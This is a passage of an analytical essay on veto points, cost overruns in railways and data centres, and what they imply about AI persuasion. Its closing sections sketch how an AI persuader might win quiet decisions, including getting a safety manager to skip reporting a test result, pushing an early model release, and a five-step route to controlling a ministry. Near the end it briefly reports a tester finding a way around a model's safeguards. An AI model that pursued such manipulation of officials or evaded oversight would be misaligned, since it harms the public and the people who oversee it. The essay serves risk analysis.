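However, overruns can be common even if nobody is biased. The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that governments tend to choose projects that happen to have low estimates. Suppose 100 projects will each cost $10 billion, and honest planners estimate half of them at $8 billion and half at $12 billion. If the government funds only those estimated at less than $10 billion, all 50 projects it builds will go 25 percent over budget. Nobody will discover the 50 overestimates, because the government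 won't build those projects.

This selection effect probably explains some of the record. It explains nuclear power's overruns less well, because honest errors would have to be enormous to produce an average of 120 percent. But without documents or confessions, it is very hard to tell a lie from wishful thinking in any one case.

If promoters often understate costs deliberately, megaprojects show that persuasion can work very well on institutions. The promoters convinced ministers, legislators and sometimes voters, and the failure came later, when the builders could not deliver at the promised price. A promoter who wanted a contract or an opening ceremony may be satisfied with that outcome, but one who wanted a working railway will not be. An AI that could write a more convincing low estimate would help the first promoter more.

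Officials can defend themselves by ignoring the promoter's story and looking at how similar projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes this method, called reference class forecasting. For a railway, British guidance based on Flyvbjerg's data suggested adding 40 percent to the cost estimate for an even chance of staying within the increased budget, and 57 percent for a four-in-five chance.

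Better forecasts wouldn't help with every cause of failure. Niehaus (2025), in *From Vetocracy to Capacity*, names four such causes in American transport projects. Environmental reviews give opponents repeated chances to sue. Agencies have lost their own experts and depend on consultants. Contractors win work with artificially low bids and then recover the money through lawsuits and contract changes. Different parts of government fight over who is in charge.

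These causes are hard to separate, because the power to veto a project can show up as a cost overrun. If a town drops its objection in return for a tunnel, the project goes ahead and the accounts show only a more expensive railway. An agency with too few experts may also take years to answer an objection that a better-staffed one would have settled in a month.

### California's high-speed railway

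In November 2008, about 53 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 1A, which let the state borrow $9.95 billion, nearly all of it for high-speed rail. According to Niehaus, the original promise was a line between Los Angeles and San Francisco by 2020 for $33 billion.

The first failure was the estimate, which the state's High-Speed Rail Authority revised in late 2011 to a cost of about $98 billion and an opening in 2033. Part of the increase came from inflation over a longer schedule, and part from extra viaducts and tunnels, some of which communities along the route had wanted. The next year the authority cut the cost estimate to $68 billion, mostly by planning to share existing tracks near the two cities.

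The bonds would also have covered less than a third of even the original $33 billion, and the plan relied on the federal government and private investors for the rest. The Obama administration awarded about $3.5 billion in 2009 and 2010. Then Republicans won the House, and Congress stopped providing money for the project. Congress's refusal was a veto, but the promoters had also forecast badly by planning as if Congress would keep agreeing. In 2012 the state senate released the first construction money with exactly the 21 votes it needed.

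Opponents sued repeatedly. Kings County and local landowners argued that the authority's funding plan broke the promises in Proposition 1A. A Sacramento judge agreed in 2013, which held up the bonds until an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2014. Several towns near San Francisco challenged the route under the state's environmental law and forced the authority to redo part of its study, but they did not change the route. These vetoes were temporary, but they and the reviews behind them took a lot of time. The authority did not finish its environmental studies for the whole route between San Francisco and Los Angeles until 2024.

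Poor management caused most of the trouble over land. The authority signed its first construction contract in 2013, before it had bought most of the land it needed, and contractors had to wait while it negotiated for each parcel. The state can take land for a public purpose, so owners could not refuse to sell, but they could dispute the price. In 2018 the state auditor blamed hundreds of millions of dollars of extra costs on the decision to start building before the land, the utility lines and the agreements with other railways were ready. The authority rushed partly because much of the federal money would expire in 2017.

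In February 2019 California's new governor, Gavin Newsom, said there was no path to a complete high-speed line for the time being and that the state would finish a section between Merced and Bakersfield, in the Central Valley. The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib that month, called California an almost perfect place for high-speed rail because it had two huge cities the right distance apart, a rich tax base, an enthusiastic former governor and a dominant party that liked trains. Sumner blamed that party for refusing to shorten environmental reviews or hire cheaper foreign builders. Its members already supported the railway, so a persuader would have had to change their minds about the reviews and the builders.

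Federal support depended on who was president. The first Trump administration cancelled $929 million in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2021 and awarded about $3.1 billion more in 2023. The second Trump administration withdrew $4 billion in 2025. By then the authority had repeatedly missed the funding agreement's deadlines for buying trains, according to *California bullet train agency CEO resigns amid travel scandal* (Yu, 2026). California sued to get the money back but dropped the case in December 2025. Both a veto and poor management contributed to this setback. An administration that disliked the project would probably have looked for a reason to stop paying, and the missed deadlines were a good one.

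The state has kept funding the railway, and in 2025 the legislature promised it $1 billion a year until 2045 from the sale of carbon permits. The next year the rail authority asked lawmakers for more revenue and less red tape, but only one of the policies it wanted became law (Yu, 2026, *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals*). Those refusals were vetoes, even though the legislature had approved two decades of funding the year before.

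KPBS's *High-speed rail board limits CEO contract authority after $600,000 travel scandal* (2026) puts the cost of California's high-speed rail project at $126 billion, nearly four times the original promise, though some of the difference is inflation. Devitt's *California bullet train preps private partner, OKs business plan* (2026) reports that the rail authority's board approved a new business plan and a six-month agreement with a possible private partner in June 2026. In October the authority's chief executive, Ian Choudri, resigned after investigators found that consultants had spent nearly $600,000 of public money on questionable travel, including first-class flights. The spending was bad management, but it amounted to only about 0.0005 percent of the project's cost. The authority is still building the 171 miles between Merced and Bakersfield.

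### Britain's High Speed Two

British ministers first estimated that High Speed Two (HS2) would cost £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, according to Newswav's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039*. The estimate covered a line from London to Birmingham with branches to Manchester and Leeds, and the first trains were due in 2026.

The House of Commons approved the bill for HS2's London–Birmingham section by 399 votes to 44 in 2016, and it became law in February 2017. But people along the route could ask a parliamentary committee for changes, and more than 2,000 petitions arrived. Rail Engineer's *HS2 reset* says that tunnels and other requirements added at this stage raised the cost significantly. Here the possibility of a veto won objectors some of the changes they wanted without stopping the railway.

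The Act gave HS2 planning permission in principle. Local councils still had to approve detailed plans, as a court explained in *London Borough of Hillingdon, R (on the application of)*, a dispute over one such approval. Solihull Council's *HS2 Planning Tracker* (2026) lists an application from August 2018 to dig three ponds and build a bank where reptiles could bask. The council approved it, and the next application in the list is for two ponds instead of three.

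In November 2024 Jon Thompson, then chair of HS2 Ltd, the government company building the railway, said that the company needed 8,276 consents from other public bodies. The consents have mostly been granted. Councils can refuse only on limited grounds, and HS2 Ltd can appeal. By the arithmetic that made Oakland's 70 clearances look hopeless, even a 99.9 percent chance of getting each consent would have left the railway about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting them all.

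Thompson's example of the burden was a structure costing more than £100 million to keep bats away from trains near a wood in Buckinghamshire. The council refused the plans, but HS2 Ltd won on appeal. Natural England (2024), the government's wildlife adviser, replied that it had not required the structure. Either way, it would take about 360 such structures to account for the rise in HS2's cost since 2020. Delays from disputes over consents may have cost more than the concessions, but nobody seems to have published a reliable total.

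A court victory doesn't necessarily stop construction either. HS2 Ltd lengthened a tunnel near Birmingham by 2.9 kilometres, and North Warwickshire Borough Council sued, arguing that the 2017 Act did not cover the change. In 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed that the extension lacked planning permission, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HS2 tunnel extension lacked deemed planning permission, Court of Appeal rules*. By then HS2 Ltd had built the extension. The judges declared that the government had misread the law but did not quash its approval.

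Bad estimates did far more damage. Stephen Lovegrove's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026) lists the official estimates, which appear to be for the London–Birmingham section in constant prices. They rose from £20.5 billion in 2012 to £26.8 billion in 2013 and £44.6 billion in 2020, when ministers gave the final go-ahead. The estimate had more than doubled by then, but the people who could have refused still agreed. By 2026 it was £82.2 billion. Adding Flyvbjerg's 57 percent to the 2013 figure would have given about £42 billion, close to the 2020 estimate but only about half the latest one.

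Lovegrove explains the rest largely by poor management. HS2 Ltd awarded its main construction contracts before the designs were ready, on terms that handled risk badly. Its board was supposed to challenge the managers, but interviewees told Lovegrove that the chair and executives had become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail. One board member complained in 2019 that the data the board received obscured bad news. The government department in charge used the same data and lacked the expertise to question it. Ministers also pressed everyone to keep going. This looks at least as much like self-deception as a plan to deceive Parliament.

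*HS2 reset*, a May 2026 statement to Parliament by the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, attributes two-thirds of the latest cost increase to misunderstanding of the work, underestimation and inefficiency, and one-third to inflation. Alexander had an obvious reason to blame earlier governments, but the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), an independent review for Parliament, gives similar causes for the rise since 2020: changes in the plan, underestimation and inefficient delivery. Some of the changes in the plan may have been concessions to objectors, so vetoes could be responsible for part of the increase.

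Vetoes did stop most of HS2 north of Birmingham. In 2021 the government dropped most of the branch to Leeds. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cancelled the line to Manchester, although Parliament had already passed an Act for its first stretch. Rising costs were his main reason, so a bad estimate led to the veto. The cancellation means HS2's trains will have to continue north on existing track, where the stations are too short for trains of the planned length. According to the National Audit Office, shorter trains would provide fewer seats than today's service.

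Sunak cancelled a section where the main construction had not begun. Work on the London–Birmingham section has continued despite much worse news about its costs. The transport department calculates that if it had known the current costs in 2020, the benefit-cost ratio would have been only 0.3 to 0.4, which it classes as poor value. It puts the ratio for finishing the line now at 1.5 to 6.4.

The ratio is so much higher because the department ignores money already spent and subtracts the cost of cancelling from the cost of finishing. Suppose finishing a railway costs £50 billion and brings £30 billion of benefits, a ratio of 0.6. If filling in the tunnels, restoring the land and paying off the contractors would cost £30 billion, finishing costs only £20 billion more than cancelling, and the ratio becomes 1.5. Alexander told Parliament that cancelling HS2 could cost almost as much as completing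 it. This works much like Brown's hole in the ground, whether or not anyone at HS2 intended it. A promoter has to win the argument about cost only until construction is well under way, because after that even an honest calculation may favour finishing.

The government now expects the London–Birmingham line to cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. Trains should start running from Old Oak Common, in west London, to Birmingham between 2036 and 2039, and from Euston, in central London, between 2040 and 2043. HS2 Ltd had spent £46.8 billion by March 2026, including money for the cancelled sections, and in November its machines passed the halfway point of the tunnel to Euston, according to HS2 Ltd's *HS2 tunnel boring machines reach halfway on journey to Euston* (2026).

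The veto on the Manchester line may not be final. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, was outraged when Sunak cancelled the line, and he is now prime minister. Vickers (2026) reports in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* that his government is planning to restore the link. The government has kept some of the land.

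## Whether veto points cause the failures, and what that implies for AI

In both California and Britain, vetoes, bad estimates and poor management made one another worse, so researchers can't tell from either railway how much damage the vetoes did alone. They can learn more from the US interstate highways, which come close to being a case where a country kept building the same thing for decades while people's power to object to it grew.

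### The same road at three times the price

Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, calculated what states spent on each new mile of interstate between 1958 and 1993. Federal standards made the roads fairly uniform, and planners had chosen most of the routes before construction began. Yet in 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8.5 million at first and roughly three times as much by the mid-1980s.

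Most of the obvious explanations don't account for the increase. Slope, water and population density explain almost none of it, which suggests that states were not just leaving the hardest miles until last. Wages and materials prices rose little after inflation. Land can't explain much, since land and preliminary engineering together never made up more than 28 percent of a year's spending.

States built more into each mile after 1970. Elevated sections became 28 percent more common, routes became less direct, and states began putting up noise walls, which had hardly existed before.

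Brooks and Liscow suggest that part of the increase was caused by "citizen voice", their term for the laws, court rulings and social movements that gave people more direct influence over government from the late 1960s. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1971, in a case about a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge agencies in court.

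Interstate 696, near Detroit, has one section built before these changes and one built after. The state built the first in the 1960s with little opposition. The second, which cost three times as much, would have split a largely Jewish community. After decades of objections and lawsuits, the state agreed to hire a rabbi as a consultant, sink the whole section below ground level, build three 700-foot plazas over it, and add noise walls and footpaths.

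People also became richer over these decades, and richer people may want quieter roads whether or not they can sue. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for 53 percent of the increase in cost. When Brooks and Liscow added the number of court cases that mention land use, the figure rose only to 65 percent. The case count alone accounts for 38 percent, but most of that overlaps with incomes and house prices, and a case can mention land use without involving a highway.

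The timing is better evidence, because higher incomes had no clear relationship with the cost per mile before 1970 but a strong one afterwards. That would make sense if money became more useful once people had a way to object. Brooks and Liscow, however, call their discussion of citizen voice speculative.

They also found that the number of governments per person explained no significant part of the increase in costs. This counts against the idea that more public bodies always mean higher costs, though many of those bodies had no say over highways.

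Who paid for the concessions may have mattered more. The federal government covered 90 percent of the cost of new interstates, so a state that agreed to a $10 million noise wall paid only $1 million of it. State officials therefore lost little by agreeing to expensive changes in return for objectors' consent.

The states finished nearly all of the system, though it took more than 40 years instead of the 13 officials had expected. Protesters stopped some city sections completely, so those sections don't appear in the cost per mile.

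Not all of the extra spending was waste, either. A state that builds a highway without a noise wall saves money, but the neighbours have to live with the noise. The early interstates were cheap partly because the people whose homes were in the way had little power to make anyone take their losses into account.

### Cheap subways in countries with many vetoes

The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, compared new lines in New York, Boston, Stockholm, Istanbul and several Italian cities. It estimated that the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line would have with cheaper cities' methods.

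Much of the difference came from decisions inside the transit agencies. New York dug stations far larger than its trains needed, designed each one separately and relied heavily on consultants. Boston's transit authority put only a handful of its own staff in charge of extending its Green Line. In 2015, after the estimated cost rose from about $2 billion to about $3 billion, the authority halted the project and simplified the stations.

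Vetoes contributed too, because other public bodies could hold up the work and the agencies often gave them what they asked for. But the researchers put more weight on station design, staffing and contracts. In Stockholm, costs have risen as the city has relied more on consultants and on contracts that shift risk to builders, without a comparable increase in the number of people who could block projects.

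Labour is another large part of the cost gap. Niehaus reports that it makes up 40 to 60 percent of project costs in the United States, compared with 19 to 30 percent in peer nations, and that a kilometre of heavy rail costs three times as much in the United States as in Sweden. Suppose a line costs $900 million in the United States, half of it labour, and $300 million in Sweden, a quarter of it labour. Labour then costs $450 million in the United States and $75 million in Sweden, which accounts for $375 million of the $600 million difference. Poor organisation could explain the extra labour cost, and so could unions that win larger crews because they can stop the work.

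Italy is evidence against blaming vetoes alone. It has coalition governments and two equally powerful legislative chambers, so by Tsebelis's count it has many veto players, and heritage officials can halt a dig that runs into Roman remains. Yet its cities build subways for a fraction of what New York pays. The Transit Costs Project attributes much of this to reforms that made contracts more transparent after the corruption scandals of the 1990s. However, coalition parties decide on laws, not station locations, so a country with many vetoes over legislation can still have few over building a subway.

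Referendums let Swiss voters block national health insurance for decades. But voters also approved a set of rail tunnels under the Alps in 1992 and the money for them in 1998, and one of these, the 57-kilometre Gotthard Base Tunnel, opened in 2016. A veto point can help a project if it settles the argument, and after two national votes opponents could hardly claim that the public hadn't been consulted.

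Projects can also fail when almost nobody can veto them. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, announced The Line, a city 170 kilometres long, in a country with no elected legislature to object. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials had cut the expected population for 2030 from 1.5 million to fewer than 300,000, and planned to finish only 2.4 kilometres by then. The project was limited by money and engineering. An early veto might have saved the government a great deal of money.

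Berlin's new airport won its main court case in 2006 and was due to open in 2011, but it didn't open until 2020. In 2012, inspectors refused to approve it because the fire protection system didn't work. That refusal would count as a veto, but the builders' mistakes caused it, and persuading the inspectors would not have made the building safe.

### How long reviews take, and how often opponents sue

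Under NEPA, a US agency must write an environmental impact statement for a project likely to have significant effects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Half took less than about 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six. Niehaus gives averages for highway projects of 2.2 years in the 1970s and 6.6 years by 2011. These figures appear to cover only the review, not the construction.

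Fewer than 1 percent of NEPA reviews require a long environmental impact statement. Most projects need only a short document confirming that they fall in a category with minor effects. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents sue over about one NEPA decision in 450.

Large projects are much more likely to end up in court. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson studied major energy and transport projects that completed full environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. They found that 28 percent faced lawsuits, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

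Most of these challenges fail. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, found that agencies won about 80 percent of the NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. If that rate held for the large projects, opponents would challenge 28 of every 100 in court and win against about six.

But opponents can gain a lot from a lawsuit even if they lose, because it can delay the project. In the Breakthrough Institute's sample, an average of 4.2 years passed between the review and the appeals court's decision. If a project's costs rise by 5 percent a year, a four-year wait makes it about 22 percent more expensive. Builders can often keep working during a lawsuit unless a judge orders them to stop, but lenders may not want to finance a project that a court could still block.

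Reviews also take a long time for reasons other than opposition. Agencies pause them when money runs out or the sponsor changes the design, and much of the remaining time goes to studies and drafting. AI could speed up the studies and drafting without persuading anyone. It could do less about an opponent who will sue over a study regardless of its findings, although a more thorough study would be easier to defend in court.

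Niehaus describes a cycle in which rising costs provoke opposition, opposition causes delays, and delays raise costs again. An agency with good engineers and a realistic budget would give opponents fewer reasons to object, and would have more time and money to deal with those who objected anyway. Vetoes make large projects slower and more expensive, but countries with many of them can still build well, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Fukuyama's city seems to illustrate.

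### Data centres as a present-day test

The companies building data centres for AI still lose votes in county planning meetings, even though they have enormous budgets and the Trump administration wants them to build quickly. Some of them also make the models that out-persuade people in experiments.

Several groups have tried to count how often local opposition blocks or delays data center projects. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, covers projects that were blocked or delayed this way. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers investment that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a separate count by Relae of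 projects that stopped because of community pushback.

| Source of the count | Quarter of 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | Third | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | Third | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |

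The values are rough. Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and only about 60 percent of projects disclose what they plan to spend. Some developers also propose the same facility in several places, so they may still spend the money for a cancelled project at another site.

Relae's 16 projects include clear examples of formal vetoes. Local governments refused seven of the projects and stopped another four with zoning bans, and the developers withdrew the other five. According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

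Data centre construction has boomed nonetheless. Spending on the buildings, excluding the servers inside, reached an annual rate of $85 billion, 73 percent more than a year earlier (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs* lists $160 billion of projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026.

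The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The company xAI finished its first Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but it saved time by moving into an existing factory, and Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical.

Developers can lose so many fights and still build so much because a data centre can usually go somewhere else. Suppose every site has a 50 percent chance of approval and the decisions are independent. A company that needs one data centre and applies in four counties has a 94 percent chance of at least one approval. A railway that must cross ten counties needs all ten to approve, so its chance is about 1 in 1,000, even though each county board is no harder to persuade.

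That advantage disappears if one person can refuse for everybody. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on approvals that could delay about 300 large data centres, though many other projects fell outside it (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). He extended the pause to environmental permits in September, shortly before an election (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). In Maine, a statewide ban failed by one vote in the House. Opponents who are losing county by county have good reason to take their case to the state.

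Vetoes also aren't the only thing holding data centres back. In February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 to be late or never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists local opposition among the causes, along with shortages of power and grid equipment, which a developer would still face after winning over every neighbour.

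These fights are only indirect evidence about AI persuasion. Nobody has reported how much the developers relied on AI to make their case, and many of the applicants are property companies, not AI companies. Residents who expect higher electricity bills may also understand their own interests well. Still, money, allies in Washington and access to capable AI have not been enough to win over many county boards.

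### How many people have to agree

Railways and data centres both need land, power and public permission, but many things a persuader might want need none of these. The table gives rough figures for a typical democracy, and the details vary a good deal between countries.

| Aim | Who has to agree | Usual time | When opponents can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a railway | Voters or legislators, funders, and bodies that grant hundreds or thousands of consents | 10 to 30 years | Before work starts |
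| Pass a statute | Committee chairs, one or two chambers, often a president or governor | Months to years | Usually before the vote |
| Win a government contract | The officials who define the need, score the bids and approve payment | Months | When officials invite bids or announce the winner |
| Get someone appointed | One senior official, sometimes with a confirming vote | Weeks to months | When the official announces it |
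| Get a company to release an AI model | A chief executive and a few colleagues, sometimes a board or a government that wants to test it first | Days to months | Often on the day of release |
| Get an official not to act | One person | Minutes | Perhaps never |

Megaprojects belong in the top row, so their failures are evidence about aims that are ambitious, visible, physical and slow, and much weaker evidence about the aims in the bottom rows.

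Suppose a persuader can raise each person's chance of agreeing from 50 to 80 percent, and all of them decide independently.

| People who must agree | Chance without the persuader | Chance with the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 70 | Practically zero | 1 in 6 million |

This persuader would seem useless to an observer who looked only at projects with 70 approvals, but an observer who looked at decisions by three people would see success quadruple.

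The difficulty of each approval matters as well as the number. HS2 got most of its thousands of consents, whereas a single confirming vote can be very hard to win. It may matter as much whether opponents can see the decision being made. Opponents of a railway have years to read the plans, raise money and hire lawyers. If a safety manager at an AI company decides that a strange test result isn't worth reporting, there is no plan to read, and the people who would have objected may not know that anyone made a decision.

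The law also often gives outsiders less power to challenge inaction than action. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the US Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court ruled that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A persuader who wants an agency to leave a client alone may therefore need to convince only the official handling the case, while one who wants it to fine a competitor has to prepare for an appeal.

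Physical work also limits persuaders, because concrete takes time to set whatever anyone believes. An AI that wanted its own factories or power stations would face this limit, along with many of the permits. It could avoid some of these obstacles by renting what other people had already built. The railway record is therefore more relevant to an AI that has to build new infrastructure than to one that can take over or borrow what exists.

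A large aim can also consist of many small ones. Someone who wants control of a ministry might need two appointments, one contract for an AI adviser, and two inspectors who don't look closely. If each step has an 80 percent chance, all five succeed 33 percent of the time. That is far better than a railway's odds, and a persuader who fails with one candidate or inspector can often wait for the next. But each step leaves someone who could later reveal the plan, and the five steps don't include the continuing cooperation of the ministry's staff, which control also requires. Taking over a country would require more steps, and at some point people would notice.

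The failures of megaprojects suggest that an AI that could out-argue everyone would still struggle to get a new railway built on time, and would probably struggle to rebuild an economy quickly through ordinary politics. They don't show that it would struggle to persuade people to release a model early, ignore a warning or promote an ally.

### The decisions nobody studies

Large failures also attract far more attention than small successes. Auditors, journalists and parliamentary committees have written thousands of pages about HS2, but nobody writes a report when an official reads a persuasive memo and decides to leave a company alone.

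This can badly distort the record even if each case study is accurate. Suppose persuaders attempt 50 large projects and succeed in 10, and seek 1,000 quiet decisions and get 800 of them. Their overall success rate is 77 percent. If researchers study all the large projects but only one in every 100 quiet decisions, they will see about 18 successes in 60 cases, or 30 percent.

There are also biases in the other direction. A builder who expects a refusal may never apply, so the strongest vetoes can leave no trace. Failed attempts at quiet persuasion also go unnoticed when an official ignores the memo and forgets about it. Successful lobbying that becomes public tends to involve a scandal, which can make lobbyists seem more powerful than they are. We therefore don't know how often persuaders win quiet decisions, and the 80 percent above is only an illustration.

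Baumgartner and colleagues avoided some of this problem by including obscure issues in their lobbying study. Researchers could similarly draw a random sample of an agency's files, including complaints it chose not to pursue, and record who had contacted the official and what the official decided. Agencies that adopt AI advisers could also keep the advice with each file. Auditors could then compare what officials did when the AI recommended leaving a case alone with what they did in similar cases where it gave no advice.

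## Whether veto points hold when leaders want them gone

A persuader who faces a long list of approvals can also try to shorten the list. Veto points are rules, and people with enough power can change, suspend or ignore them.

| Method | Example | Who had to go along |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | After President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, the Interior Department said it would finish its longest environmental reviews of some energy projects in about 28 days | The president and the department |
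| Pass a law | The Single European Act ended national vetoes on many questions | Every member government |
| Narrow what courts review | In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on environmental studies | A majority of the justices |
| Replace the people who decide | In 2011 Hungary's parliament cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them | A parliamentary majority |
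| Defy a refusal | In 1861 Abraham Lincoln's army kept holding a prisoner after the chief justice ruled the detention unlawful | The officers holding him |

A leader who can't get a new law past the existing veto players may be able to declare an emergency with only one signature. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States and says courts usually defer to a president who invokes one.

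Veto points don't always hold when leaders want them gone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he gave them back. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency law President Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise tariffs. He announced new ones the same day under a different law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling did block his use of the emergency law, but it changed the legal basis for his tariffs more than the policy itself.

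### Three projects that went fast

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and Congress approved most of the money without knowing what it was for. The army took the land it wanted at Hanford, in Washington state, and gave some residents about a month to leave. The first large reactor there was running roughly a year after construction began. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in defence spending, started asking about the site. The secretary of war told him by phone that it was a secret project of great importance, and Truman agreed to stop. This veto point failed after one call because Truman trusted the secretary and the country was at war.

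France's government announced a huge expansion of nuclear power in March 1974, months after an oil embargo had shown how much the country depended on imported fuel. It did not ask parliament to vote on the plan. The state owned the electricity company, which built the same few reactor designs again and again, and by 1990 nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity. Protesters could not stop the programme, but François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, after winning the 1981 presidential election.

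Having few veto points can't fully explain how quickly France built reactors. The same company started another reactor at Flamanville in 2007, planning to finish in about five years, and took 17 years. By then regulators were stricter, but the builders were also out of practice and were working from a new design.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, left its most important veto in place. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which saved time but risked wasting public money if a trial failed. An existing law shielded the manufacturers from most lawsuits. But the Food and Drug Administration still had to authorise each vaccine, and in October 2020 it insisted on about two months of safety data from a typical volunteer, which ruled out a vaccine before the November election. It authorised the first one in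 December.

In each case a crisis had already persuaded most of the people who mattered that the goal was worth the cost, and the government was paying. But people remember these projects because they worked. After the oil shocks, the US Congress created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help industry produce 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, but abolished it before then, after it had achieved very little. France let its leaders skip the vetoes during the same oil crisis, but in 1980 the US House refused to create a board that President Carter had requested to speed energy projects past other agencies' rules.

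Speed also caused problems that a veto might have prevented. The US government still expects the Hanford cleanup to take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Fewer federal vetoes, more local ones

American politicians of both parties have recently tried to remove veto points in peacetime, but the Supreme Court acted first. In the Seven County case, it told judges to defer to agencies and ruled 8–0 that the agency approving the Utah railway did not have to study other projects separate in time and place, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Judges also no longer have to strike down an approval while the agency repairs a flawed study, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out.

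Agencies were already winning about four in five of these cases on appeal, so the ruling can't change the outcome for many projects. It may do more to shorten the studies, because officials have less reason to add hundreds of pages to protect themselves in court.

Courts can also remove the need for a clearance by changing what a law covers. Willson (2026), in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reports that a ruling narrowing the Clean Water Act has let new data centres move quickly through federal permitting. Their developers no longer needed the permits, so they didn't have to persuade the officials who issue them.

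Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It sets tighter deadlines for reviews and limits states' power to challenge projects over water quality. It also cuts the time opponents have to sue over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). A lender who won't finance a power line until the deadline passes would now wait five months. But a group that sues on the last day can still keep the case going for years.

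To remove veto points from permitting by law, supporters first had to get a bill past the veto points in Congress. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) describes years of negotiation among two Republican and two Democratic senators. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*), only two votes more than it takes to end a filibuster. The sponsors still want different things from it. Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democrats, hopes for more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support. The sponsors could agree on a faster process because they didn't have to agree on what people would build with it.

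The law does not change most data centre fights. In July 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and offer them federal land, but most developers build on private land, where states and counties decide. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) report in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centres in the November midterm elections, including at least 17 complete bans. New governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres.

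Those votes came before the president signed the law, so the law did not cause them. They show that opponents who lose a veto in Washington can often find another at a lower level of government. Jacob Hochard, an economist whom Liu and colleagues interviewed, expects developers to respond with bigger side payments, such as a new school or ballpark.

### A veto by letter

An executive can create a veto as well as remove one. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that, by Anthropic's account, ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

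The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, whereas a new regulation usually requires public notice and time for comments. The department had sent such letters to chip makers, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help people build a cyber weapon. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

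The legal basis was also doubtful. It isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to that kind of remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Trump's own executive order on frontier AI had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

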